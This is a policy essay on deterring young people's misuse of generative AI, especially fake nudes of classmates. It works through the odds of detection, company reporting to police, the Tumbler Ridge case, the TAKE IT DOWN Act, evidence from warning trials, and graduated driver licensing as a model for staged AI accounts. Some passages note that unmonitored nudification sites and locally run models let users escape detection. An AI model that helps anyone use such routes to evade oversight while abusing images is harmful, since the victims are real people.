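Suppose the 15-year-old makes a fake nude of a classmate. The company whose tool he used may notice, work out who he is and tell the police. Or the classmate may find out and tell the school, which then has to work out who made the image. Each route leads to him only if every step succeeds, so the chance of catching him that way is the chances of the individual steps multiplied together.

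| Company's route | Chance | Victim's route | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It flags the request | 60% | The classmate finds out | 40% |
| It can link the account to a person | 80% | The classmate tells the school | 34% |
| It tells the police | 10% | The school works out who did it | 60% |
| The police take action | 50% | The school punishes him | 70% |
| All four steps | 2.4% | All four steps | 5.7% |

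Only the 34% comes from real data: it is the share of teenage victims in Thorn's survey who told their school. The rest are invented. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a penalty is

1 − (1 − 0.024) × (1 − 0.057) ≈ 8%

Most of the steps look fairly reliable on their own, but the total chance of being caught is far below 30%, the level at which perceived risk began to affect serious young offenders. For a single four-step route to reach 30%, each step would have to succeed about 74% of the time.

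Better detection adds little to the risk of prosecution when the company reports few of the people it detects. If the company flagged every request, the chance of prosecution through its reports would rise only from 2.4% to 4%. If it instead reported 20% of flagged cases to the police, up from 10%, the chance would double to 4.8%.

The risk also grows with repetition. With an 8% chance of a penalty for each image, someone who makes ten has a 57% chance of being penalized at least once. But they decide on one image at a time, and each image that goes unpunished is likely to make the next seem safer.

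A ban needs fewer steps, since the company only has to notice the misuse and close the account. In this example, that could happen 60% of the time. But a ban is a much milder penalty, especially if the user can open another account in a few minutes.

### What companies see and whom they tell

Hosted chatbots run on a company's computers, so the company can examine what people ask for. OpenAI checks conversations itself and also acts on reports from users, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account, depending partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

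Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total doesn't measure how many people misused Claude to harm others, because Anthropic can also ban accounts for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on where the service is available.

Reports to outside authorities are most common for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports sent in the same six months to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. The center reviews them and passes them to the police. A report may identify the user, as OpenAI explains in an earlier publication, but several reports can concern the same person or image, so the number of offenders is smaller.

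A sexual image of a 15-year-old classmate falls into this category even if AI made it, so a student who tries to make one with ChatGPT may run a greater risk than he realises. The risk can't deter him if he doesn't know about it. A mainstream chatbot will probably refuse anyway, which gives him a reason to look for a tool that nobody monitors.

OpenAI refers far fewer people to the police over other kinds of harm. It made just over 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure for comparison, but it plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

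The rules for these referrals concern violence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* set the standard as an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention the target, method and timing of an attack. Neither the 17-year-old's fraud nor the 30-year-old's fabricated messages would meet even the looser standard. OpenAI might ban both users, but the police would probably have to learn of the offences from the victims.

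Investigators can also ask for records. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data on 84 accounts after requests for the content of conversations, and on 307 after requests for other information. These are tiny numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Requests rose sharply in the first half of 2026, to 146 for content and 620 for other information.

A school can't easily find out from OpenAI which student made an image. OpenAI gives governments user data only under valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The school would probably need help from the police, or from a classmate willing to identify the student.

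An AI company's report to the authorities does sometimes lead to a user's arrest and punishment. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today, says that a 25-year-old Florida man began discussing a break-up with ChatGPT in March and was soon describing plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Police arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

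He had also been harassing the woman directly, and she had kept screenshots. The police therefore had a victim who could confirm the threat as well as a company that had identified the suspect, a combination that few cases of AI misuse would give them.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed early reports that the company had already banned the killer's account without telling the police (O'Leary, 2026).

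OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI closed it but did not refer it to the police because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the killer's name became public, the company found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

OpenAI detected, reviewed and banned the account, but the case never reached anyone who could investigate the user in person. The ban also did not keep the user off ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

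Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Reporting more people would also have drawbacks, because many users write about violence in fiction or in anger, and a police visit could harm someone who was never dangerous. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution when the Canadian government threatened a new law. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a practical limit, a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to check.

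The facts may become clearer in court. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### Tools that nobody monitors

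Many people who make fake nudes never use a mainstream chatbot. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind these images. People can use nudification apps and websites without any technical skill. More skilled users can download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run. People have adapted two such models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, into tens of thousands of variants designed for intimate images.

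| Tool | Who could notice the request | How misuse is most likely to come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | The company | A company report, or someone who sees the result |
| Nudification site | The site, which profits from the request | Someone who sees the result |
| Model on the user's own device | Nobody | Someone who sees the result |

A nudification site may hold payment records or internet addresses that could help the police, but its operators have little reason to report customers. When the model runs on the user's own device, no company keeps records. In the earlier calculation, the chance of being caught through the company then drops to roughly zero, leaving only the 5.7% chance of being caught through the victim. Someone who makes an image and shows it to nobody runs almost no risk of being caught.

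Strict monitoring is partly self-defeating, because if a chatbot company becomes better at catching people, careful users can move to a tool that keeps no records. The 17-year-old has weeks to find one, while the 15-year-old may use whatever appears first in a search, which could easily be a nudification site.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American federal law on these images is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone online without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime.

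The law also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

Removing an image gives the victim some redress and limits how far it spreads, but a platform can do this without anyone finding out who made the image. The criminal penalties make punishment more severe but not much more likely. They apply to publication, so the Act does not cover a student who makes an image and keeps it to himself, although other laws may if the image shows a minor.

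### Three forums after the law

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether people shared fewer fake explicit images after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, closed because a service provider had cut it off.

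The researchers tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each section devoted to fake images, they forecast activity from a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections, choosing weights that reproduced the fake-image section's activity before the law. They then compared the forecast with actual posts.

| Forum and section | Average weekly difference from forecast |
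|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17, not significant |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65, not significant |
| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294 |

Activity did not clearly fall on any of the forums, and it rose in at least one section of each. The 4chan result is the least certain, because an incident had taken the whole site down for much of late April and there were only ten sections to compare. With so few sections, even the strongest possible result would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The researchers also read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on 4chan's request board and found that 86% asked for fake explicit images. Posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

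The study can't separate the law's effect from that of the closure of MrDeepfakes. The law might have deterred some people while the closure sent others to these forums, hiding the law's effect. The post counts are some evidence against this explanation. MrDeepfakes averaged 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), and Website A alone gained more than five times that. But MrDeepfakes may have been much busier than average when it closed, so the comparison is rough.

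Other events could have raised the numbers. Activity on Website A began to climb in mid-March, when British rules on illegal content were coming into force and before the House vote. Better image tools would also increase posting in sections for fakes without affecting other sections.

The result is weak evidence that announcing a penalty does little by itself. The study ended before platforms had to meet the 48-hour deadline, and it did not measure what happened once prosecutions became more common. The users' ages are unknown, and regular contributors to a pornography forum may be much more committed than a teenager making one image on a dare.

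### Requests made in public

Anyone on X can see what people ask Grok to do in a public thread, so these threads are a good place to check whether visibility is enough to deter people. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They could analyse roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image.

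A computer model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. That is 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown. The images ranged from nudity to revealing costumes, so many would probably fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Consent was also impossible to verify.

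By then X had limited public image generation to paying subscribers and added technical restrictions on putting real people in revealing clothing. The people making these requests were therefore posting in public from accounts linked to payment details. The study has no comparable figures from before these changes, so it can't show whether the changes reduced the share. It does show that being visible and identifiable did not stop everyone.

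A small group of users did much of the harm. Of the 839 users behind the 1,526 cases, 170 made more than one such image, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the total, an average of about 34 cases each in this sample alone. Banning people after their first confirmed image could have prevented many of the later ones by cutting off their access, even if it deterred nobody.

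Fontana and colleagues did not record whether X punished these users, but earlier research suggests that they have little reason to fear it. In an audit published in 2024, researchers reported intimate images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. It quickly removed the images that they reported for breach of copyright.

### Whether warnings work at the moment of action

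An on-screen warning can remind someone of the penalty just as they are about to act, though it doesn't make punishment more likely. It could work by making them afraid of being caught, by informing them about the law, or by interrupting them. Interruption is the most promising for impulsive people because they don't have to remember or weigh anything beforehand.

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues tested warnings in a randomised trial, reported in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022). They set up a fake website that appeared to offer pornography with performers who had just turned 18. The 419 participants were men aged 18 to 30 who tried to visit it without knowing it was an experiment. Some went straight to the entrance page. Others first saw a message about harm to viewers, harm to the people shown, police's ability to trace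 viewers, or the possibility that the material was illegal.

Of the men who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with about half of those who saw a message about the police or the law. Messages about harm seem to have had less effect, although each group contained only 65 to 100 men. Every message interrupted the user, so the larger effect of the legal messages suggests that fear, or new information about the law, deterred men beyond the interruption itself. A later honeypot trial by the same research group, on a site that invited men to upload sexual images of women, also found that warnings reduced attempts.

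These are the best experiments on the question, because each person saw a randomly chosen message. However, they measured only whether someone clicked, and a man who turned back may have gone to another site. About half of those who saw a legal warning carried on.

The reThink chatbot was a larger test in real conditions. When people in the UK searched Pornhub for terms associated with child sexual abuse, the site showed a warning and a chatbot that offered confidential help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that searches for such material fell while the chatbot was running. In 82% of sessions where the warning appeared, the user did not search for such material again.

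The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023, but people asked it for more information about help only 1,656 times, or about once in 1,700 appearances. Most of those who stopped therefore did so without asking about help, which suggests that the warning interrupted them and perhaps made some fear they had been noticed. The 82% figure has no control group, and the searches also returned no results, so the block may have led some people to give up even without a warning.

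British police have tried reaching people even earlier. Booter services knock a website or an online gaming opponent offline by flooding the connection with traffic, often for a few tens of dollars a month. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling young people who searched for these services that such attacks are illegal.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The advertisements mainly gave information, although a message from the police may also have frightened some people. The campaign was not randomly assigned, so another difference between the countries could explain the result.

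The same study found that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. A coordinated FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the closure of booter sites, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. For this kind of offence, telling potential customers about the law as they searched may have done more to prevent attacks than publicising court cases, and removing the services had the clearest effect.

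| Measure | Evidence | Most likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot warnings | Randomised trial | Fear and information, as well as interruption |
| reThink chatbot | Before-and-after comparison | Interruption, helped by blocked results |
| Police advertisements | Comparison between countries | Information, perhaps with some fear |

Some AI companies already use similar methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announces messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Nudification sites have no incentive to show such messages, but search engines and social networks could show warnings before users reach those sites. Most of the young creators in Thorn's survey had found their tools through search engines and social networks.

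A warning might work best on the 30-year-old. She is alone, she would normally disapprove of what she is doing, and a pause could be enough to make her reconsider. The 17-year-old already knows that fraud is illegal and has time to decide that a general warning is a bluff. The 15-year-old is the hardest to predict, because none of these studies tested warnings on teenagers with friends beside them. The message might give him an excuse to stop, or his friends might treat it as a dare.

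## Graduated driver licensing and what it shows about young people and risk

Graduated driver licensing (GDL), which gives new drivers more freedom in stages, is the main evidence for premise 4, that limiting exposure reduces harm in a comparable group. Teenage drivers resemble teenage AI users in age and in how much their friends can influence them. But most crashes are mistakes, while most misuse of AI is deliberate, so a policy that works for driving may not work for chatbots and image tools.

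### The three stages

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, describe three stages in their review for Cochrane, a network that assesses health research:

- **Learner:** the beginner drives only with a licensed adult in the car.
- **Intermediate:** the beginner can drive alone, but only in less risky conditions. Typical rules ban driving late at night or limit the number of young passengers.
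- **Full licence:** the beginner follows the same rules as everyone else.

Every American state adopted a version of graduated licensing between 1996 and 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011), a press release on research by James Fell and colleagues. They found that the most effective laws had at least five of seven features. Three are minimum ages of 16 for a learner's permit, 17 for driving alone and 18 for a full licence. Two more are a learner period of at least six months and 50 to 100 hours of supervised driving. The other two are limits on night driving and on teenage passengers.

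Most American states apply graduated licensing only to people under 18, so anyone who waits until 18 can skip it. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) noted that New Jersey was the only state to put older beginners through the full process. Canada, Australia and New Zealand generally cover all new drivers, or at least those up to 25.

### Why the rules target situations

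Before GDL, driver training and enforcement had disappointing results. Russell and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that formal driver training reduced crashes. Some studies linked training to more crashes, perhaps because it put more young people on the road. Enforcement alone did not seem to make up for inexperience either.

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) limits teenagers' exposure to risky situations, such as driving at 1 a.m. with four friends in the car. It doesn't depend on changing their attitude to risk, so it can protect even a 16-year-old who thinks he is invincible.

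Graduated licensing limits passengers because a fatal crash appears more likely when a young driver carries them. *Young Drivers and Their Passengers* (2015) reviews 17 studies of drivers aged 24 or under. In the studies with significant results, the risk of a fatal crash was 1.24 to 1.89 times as high with at least one passenger as when driving alone, and 1.70 to 2.92 times as high with two or more. The risk was higher with male passengers than with female ones. These are correlations, and trips with passengers may be riskier for other reasons, such as being drives home from parties. But they fit the laboratory evidence that teenagers take more risks when friends encourage them to.

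Young drivers are in the most danger when they carry friends late at night. *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2024) studied an Australian law aimed at this combination. A 2022 draft of the paper cites an estimate that American teenage drivers' death rate per mile is more than 50 times higher late at night with several peers than alone by day. In New South Wales, late-night crashes with several passengers made up 2.8% of first-year drivers' reported crashes but caused 18.3% of the deaths. A rule that affects few journeys can therefore prevent a large share of deaths.

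Inexperience adds to the risk. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* notes that crash risk typically peaks in the first two or three months after a driver gets a licence and takes 18 months to two years to fall to adult levels. The learner stage lets beginners make their early mistakes with an adult beside them.

### How much crashes fall

Russell and colleagues found 34 studies of graduated driver licensing (GDL), all with positive results. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, based on five studies (range 8% to 27%). Crashes that injured someone fell by a median of 21%, but the estimates varied more widely (2% to 46%). The version on Cochrane's website, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), has a newer date but uses the same 34 studies and the same searches, which ended in 2009.

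Most of these studies compare whole populations before and after a law, or places with and without one. They often contain little information on how strictly police enforced the rules, and anything else that made roads safer in the same years could explain part of the fall.

In *A national evaluation of the nighttime and passenger restriction components* (2011), Fell, Todd and Voas compared American states year by year to estimate the effect of individual rules. They estimated that night limits reduced 16- and 17-year-old drivers' involvement in fatal night-time crashes by 10%, and by 13% among those who had been drinking, and that passenger limits reduced their involvement in fatal crashes with teenage passengers by 9%.

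*Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015), published by the American road safety agency NHTSA, pooled 14 studies and found a larger effect for passenger limits. Where the law allowed only one teenage passenger for at least six months, 16-year-olds had 20% fewer fatal crashes with a passenger in the car. Curfews that began at midnight had no reliable effect on night-time crashes, although few studies had tested them separately.

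The NIH release, by contrast, describes midnight curfews as apparently the most effective kind. Masten (2011) found mixed results in *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, a doctoral thesis covering every state. Among 16-year-olds, there was a reliable fall in fatal crashes only when curfews began at 10 p.m. or earlier, but across ages 16 to 19, the largest estimated reduction came from curfews that began at 11 p.m.

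Evaluations of whole systems are more encouraging. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* reports that fatal crash rates among 15- to 17-year-olds were 30% lower under laws rated good than under laws rated poor. Williams (2017) reviewed the more recent research in *Graduated driver licensing (GDL) in the United States in 2016* and judged GDL a successful policy worth extending.

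### The rise at 18

Most of these results concern drivers young enough for the restrictions to apply. Masten, Foss and Marshall also looked at what happened once drivers had outgrown them, using quarterly data on fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. The abstract of their study appears in State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report* (2011). The table compares stronger programmes, which limited both night driving and passengers, with having none of the main elements of GDL.

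| Driver's age | Fatal crash involvements per 100,000 people a year, whole study | Difference under stronger GDL | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16–19 combined | | −3% | −8% to +3% |

Only the changes among 16- and 18-year-olds are statistically significant. A 12% rise at 18 can offset much of a 26% fall at 16 because fatal crashes are more common at 18. At the rates in the table, the fall amounts to about seven fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year, and the rise to between five and six. International Business Times reports the researchers' totals since 1996 as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds. A draft of the article in Masten's thesis described 75% of the reduction among younger teenagers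 as "merely delayed rather than prevented".

The draft also shows that raw figures can mislead. Drivers aged 16 to 19 were involved in 47 fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year without GDL and 30 under the stronger programmes, or 36% fewer. After the researchers allowed for long-term trends, other traffic laws and adult crash rates, the difference shrank to the 3% in the table, which could be due to chance.

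Masten and his colleagues suggest two explanations for the rise in crashes at 18. Some teenagers may wait until then to avoid the rules, so more 18-year-olds are complete beginners. Those who do go through the stages may drive less while restricted and reach 18 with less experience. Either explanation would mean that some crashes moved from age 16 to 18.

The evidence that GDL leads teenagers to delay getting a licence is mixed. Foss and colleagues found in licence records that, after GDL began, the share of new drivers who got their licence at 18 rose from 11% to 15% in California and from 7% to 12% in North Carolina. But in a national survey cited in their paper, teenagers rarely gave GDL as a reason for waiting.

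The rise in crashes is also uncertain. Foss and colleagues report that later studies generally did not find a rise, although *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that Fell and colleagues found one.

Growing older doesn't make someone a safe beginner. In California and North Carolina, people who got their licence at 16, 17 or 18 under GDL had similar crash rates in their first year. Those who started at 18 were more likely than new drivers of any other age to have an injury crash in that year, though they improved faster afterwards. Foss and colleagues were unsure how much extending GDL to older beginners would achieve, because it had already made little difference to people licensed at 17.

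The researchers who found the rise at 18 still support GDL. In UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011), Foss argues that stronger programmes are better overall. The fall at 16 was 26% under stronger programmes and 16% under weaker ones, while the rise at 18 was only slightly larger, at 12% compared with 10%. Even if GDL only postpones a fatal crash from 16 to 18, the driver gains two years of life.

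Graduated driver licensing almost certainly protects 16-year-olds while its restrictions apply to them. Its benefit across the teenage years is less certain, and probably much smaller than the figures for 16-year-olds alone suggest.

### Less driving or safer driving

Graduated driver licensing could prevent crashes by keeping teenagers off the road or by making them better drivers. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, separated these effects using police-reported crashes in 12 states from 1990 to 2005. They compared how many collisions involved two teenagers, two adults, or one of each.

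In a simple version of this kind of model, the mix of collisions helps distinguish a fall in the number of teenagers driving from an improvement in how safely they drive. If half as many teenagers drive, collisions between two teenagers fall by three-quarters, because both have to be on the road, while collisions between a teenager and an adult fall by half. If the same number drive but each is half as likely to cause a crash, collisions between two teenagers fall by only half, and those between a teenager and an adult fall by less than half because adults still cause some of them.

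The crash records suggested that teenagers drove less under GDL, with most of the drop at night. They did not drive better, either then or in later years. Moore and Morris cite other American research which similarly found that most of the reduction came from fewer teenagers getting licences, and that curfews and all-day passenger limits had no further effect once researchers allowed for this.

The New South Wales law reduced crashes without reducing the number of licences. In July 2007, the state banned drivers in their first year from carrying two or more passengers under 21 between 11 p.m. and 4:59 a.m. Moore and Morris linked the licence and crash records of about 874,000 drivers. They compared the change in night-time crashes involving several passengers with the change in similar daytime crashes, which helps to exclude the effects of other rules that began in the same month, such as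 a phone ban.

The targeted crashes fell by 57%, and hospital admissions and deaths from them fell by 58%. The improvement continued into drivers' second and third years, when the ban no longer applied to them. Crashes fell because young drivers made fewer night-time trips with groups of friends; the trips they still made were no safer. Moore and Morris think the law kept a habit from forming and may also have changed what young drivers considered normal or safe.

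This narrow ban achieved 45–90% of the reduction in deaths per teenager achieved by good American GDL systems, which delay licences and restrict many more journeys. This suggests that a well-targeted limit can achieve much of the benefit with a far smaller burden on the people it restricts.

Training may still improve skill. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) studied 136,643 people for *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete driver education as well as GDL, did better on the driving test than applicants aged 18 to 24, who were exempt. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* reports that in Ohio, which requires driver education and GDL for under-18s, people licensed before 18 also had fewer crashes soon after getting their licence than people licensed at 18.

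People who apply early may differ from those who wait, so training may not explain the whole gap. More practice does not always help. New South Wales raised its supervised driving requirement from 50 hours to 120, and two studies that Moore and Morris cite found no change in crashes.

### The role of police and parents

Night and passenger limits work only if people obey them. In New South Wales, a driver who breaks the passenger rule faces three demerit points, one short of a suspension, and a fine, which was A$581 when Moore and Morris wrote their draft. Police penalised about 1% of first-year drivers in the year after the ban began. New drivers must also display signs showing their licence stage, which helps police notice a beginner with a full car.

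Supporters of user accountability can therefore claim some of the credit for deterrence, and Moore and Morris think that it helped to form the new habit. However, it is probably easier to deter young drivers from carrying passengers than from driving recklessly. A driver can decide at eight in the evening not to take three friends out, whereas a threat against speeding has to work later, when the friends are already in the car.

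The ban had the strongest effect on crashes in which the driver had not been speeding or drinking. This suggests it worked best on people who already obeyed other road laws. A limit on exposure to risk that depends on obedience may therefore miss some of the riskiest people, much as an ordinary threat of punishment does.

The learner stage depends less on obedience because, as Masten points out, the minimum period with a learner's permit is largely automatic. The licensing authority doesn't issue the next licence until that period is over. Later limits rely more on police and parents for enforcement. Parents can keep the car keys or notice when a teenager comes home at 1 a.m., but these studies do not separate the effect of parents from that of police.

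Young drivers may also be more willing to follow rules that seem reasonable. Masten estimated that allowing one teenage passenger prevented more fatal crashes than allowing none, and suggested better compliance as one explanation. Another is that under a total ban, teenagers who would have ridden together drive separately, which puts more of them behind the wheel. Earlier research he discusses favoured a total ban, so it remains unclear which rule works better.

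### An effect on crime

GDL also seems to have reduced crime, which makes it more relevant to deliberate misuse. In *Do Nighttime Driving Restrictions Reduce Criminal Participation Among Teenagers?*, Deza and Litwok (2016) analysed American arrest data from 1995 to 2011 and estimated that GDL reduced arrests of 16- and 17-year-olds by 6%.

The effect was larger in states where the curfew applied for longer, and when petrol was cheap and teenagers would otherwise have driven more. A 2015 summary of their work adds that the night curfew reduced crime more than the passenger limit did.

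Fewer of these teenagers apparently committed crimes when driving at night became harder, even though they could still have done so on foot, by bicycle or in someone else's car. This is the best evidence from driving that limiting opportunity can prevent deliberate offences without changing the penalty for them.

Arrests may have fallen by more than crime did, because teenagers who stay at home meet fewer police officers. The estimate also covers only 16- and 17-year-olds, so it does not show whether some of the crime was delayed until age 18, as some fatal crashes may have been.

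### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Driving | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls access | One licensing authority | Many companies, and nobody for a downloaded model |
| Who can see a breach | Police, parents and other drivers | Often only the company, if anyone |
| Alternatives | Few | Many, often within minutes |
| What practice teaches | How to avoid errors | How to get better results, for good or ill |
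| Usual cause of harm | A mistake | A deliberate act |
| Who is hurt | The driver, passengers and other people | Mainly other people |

The greatest weakness in the comparison is that young people can find alternatives to a restricted AI tool. A teenager whose chatbot won't edit a classmate's photograph can search for a nudification site, whereas no rival authority will issue a licence to a teenager who has been refused one. Moore and Morris checked whether young people in New South Wales had evaded the ban by travelling with older drivers or taking fewer passengers, and found no large shift of either kind. This result is weak evidence about displacement online, because cars and willing drivers are much scarcer than image tools.

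Graduated driver licensing (GDL) relies on police or parents to catch drivers who break its limits. In New South Wales, for example, a car will still start at midnight with five teenagers inside. An AI company can apply a limit to every request on its service without such help. Limits on AI could therefore be stricter than GDL within a single service but much weaker across all the tools a teenager can reach.

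Even an imperfect barrier may stop someone who acts on impulse. If the app on the 15-year-old's phone can't edit pictures of people, the friends watching him may lose interest within a few minutes, before he finds one that can. Deza and Litwok's findings make this plausible, but switching apps is much easier than travelling across town without a car.

A supervised stage has a less obvious purpose for AI than for driving. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* attributes roughly 76–94% of young drivers' crashes to errors caused by a lack of skill and experience, so practice directly reduces the danger. Practice with a chatbot mostly teaches people to get more out of it, which is as useful to a fraudster as to a student. A parent or teacher could use the supervised stage to discuss consent and the law, but the driving studies can't show whether this would reduce misuse.

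GDL is partly a way of protecting other people from teenagers, which is also the aim of preventing AI misuse. In New South Wales, nearly all of the gains from the ban came from reduced harm to passengers and other drivers. But someone who makes a fake nude is in no physical danger, so he has one less reason to stop than a reckless driver, who risks his own life.

The possible rise in crashes at 18 suggests a risk in ending every AI restriction on a user's 18th birthday. The user could gain photo editing, voice copying and automated messaging all at once, at an age when friends still increased risk-taking in Gardner and Steinberg's experiment. Nobody knows whether earlier limits would prevent misuse or only delay it. Delay might be more useful than it is with driving, because the 15-year-old's motive involves a particular classmate and group of friends, who may be out of his life by 18.

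### What a staged AI account could look like

Most prominent proposals for young people's use of AI set a single age limit or give control to parents. In late 2025, Computer Weekly reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok accepted users aged 13 and over, while the companion service Character.AI was about to bar everyone under 18 from its chatbots. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) reports that OpenAI prefers to give teenagers access with added protections.

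Two bills in the US Senate show the same divide. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. According to *Congress Wants to Protect Kids Using AI* (Klein, 2025), it appears to allow chatbots built for school learning, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. That is a little like letting a beginner drive with an instructor. The CHATBOT Act, introduced in April 2026, would give parents a central role in customising how their children use chatbots.

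These proposals respond mainly to harm chatbots may do to young users, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. An account designed to prevent misuse would focus on functions that can be used to hurt other people. The table outlines one way to arrange such an account in stages.

| Stage | Available | Restricted | What moves the user up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Questions, schoolwork and coding exercises, with a parent or teacher linked to the account | Uploading photographs of people, copying voices, letting the AI act on other websites | Six months of use and a short lesson on consent and the law |
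| Intermediate | Images of invented people, simple corrections to real photographs, and AI actions that the user approves one by one | Changing a real person's face, body or clothing, copying voices, sending messages in bulk | A minimum age and a year without a confirmed serious violation |
| Full | The service's ordinary adult functions | Anything the service forbids everyone, including fake nudes of real people | |

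The last row matters because no stage should unlock illegal content. A full AI account shouldn't let someone generate a nude image of a classmate, just as a full driving licence doesn't permit drink-driving. The stages would apply to functions that have many legitimate uses but could be seriously misused.

New South Wales's experience is a reason to keep restrictions narrow. The kind of trip it banned makes up about 0.5% of adults' journeys, but had caused almost a fifth of first-year drivers' crash deaths. Altering photographs of real people may be a similar target for restrictions on AI. A teenager who can't do it loses some harmless fun, but can still use the service for homework, programming and most creative work.

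The conditions for moving up are harder to choose. Time and age are simple to apply once a service has established the user's age, and a user can't meet them sooner by behaving well for a week. Masten found the largest benefit from learner periods of 9 to 12 months, and NHTSA found no reliable effect for periods of up to six months.

Requiring a clean record before giving users more access to AI is appealing, but such a record is easy to misread. NHTSA found that 16-year-olds had 21% fewer crashes under graduated licensing programmes that required a clean driving record to progress, but those programmes also included other rules. An AI user's record could be clean because the company had missed the misuse or because the user had done it elsewhere. False accusations would also hold innocent users back, so anyone who lost access would need a way to appeal.

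A lesson or test could correct mistaken beliefs about the law, but a company would learn almost nothing from it about how someone behaves when friends are egging him on.

### Objections to staged access

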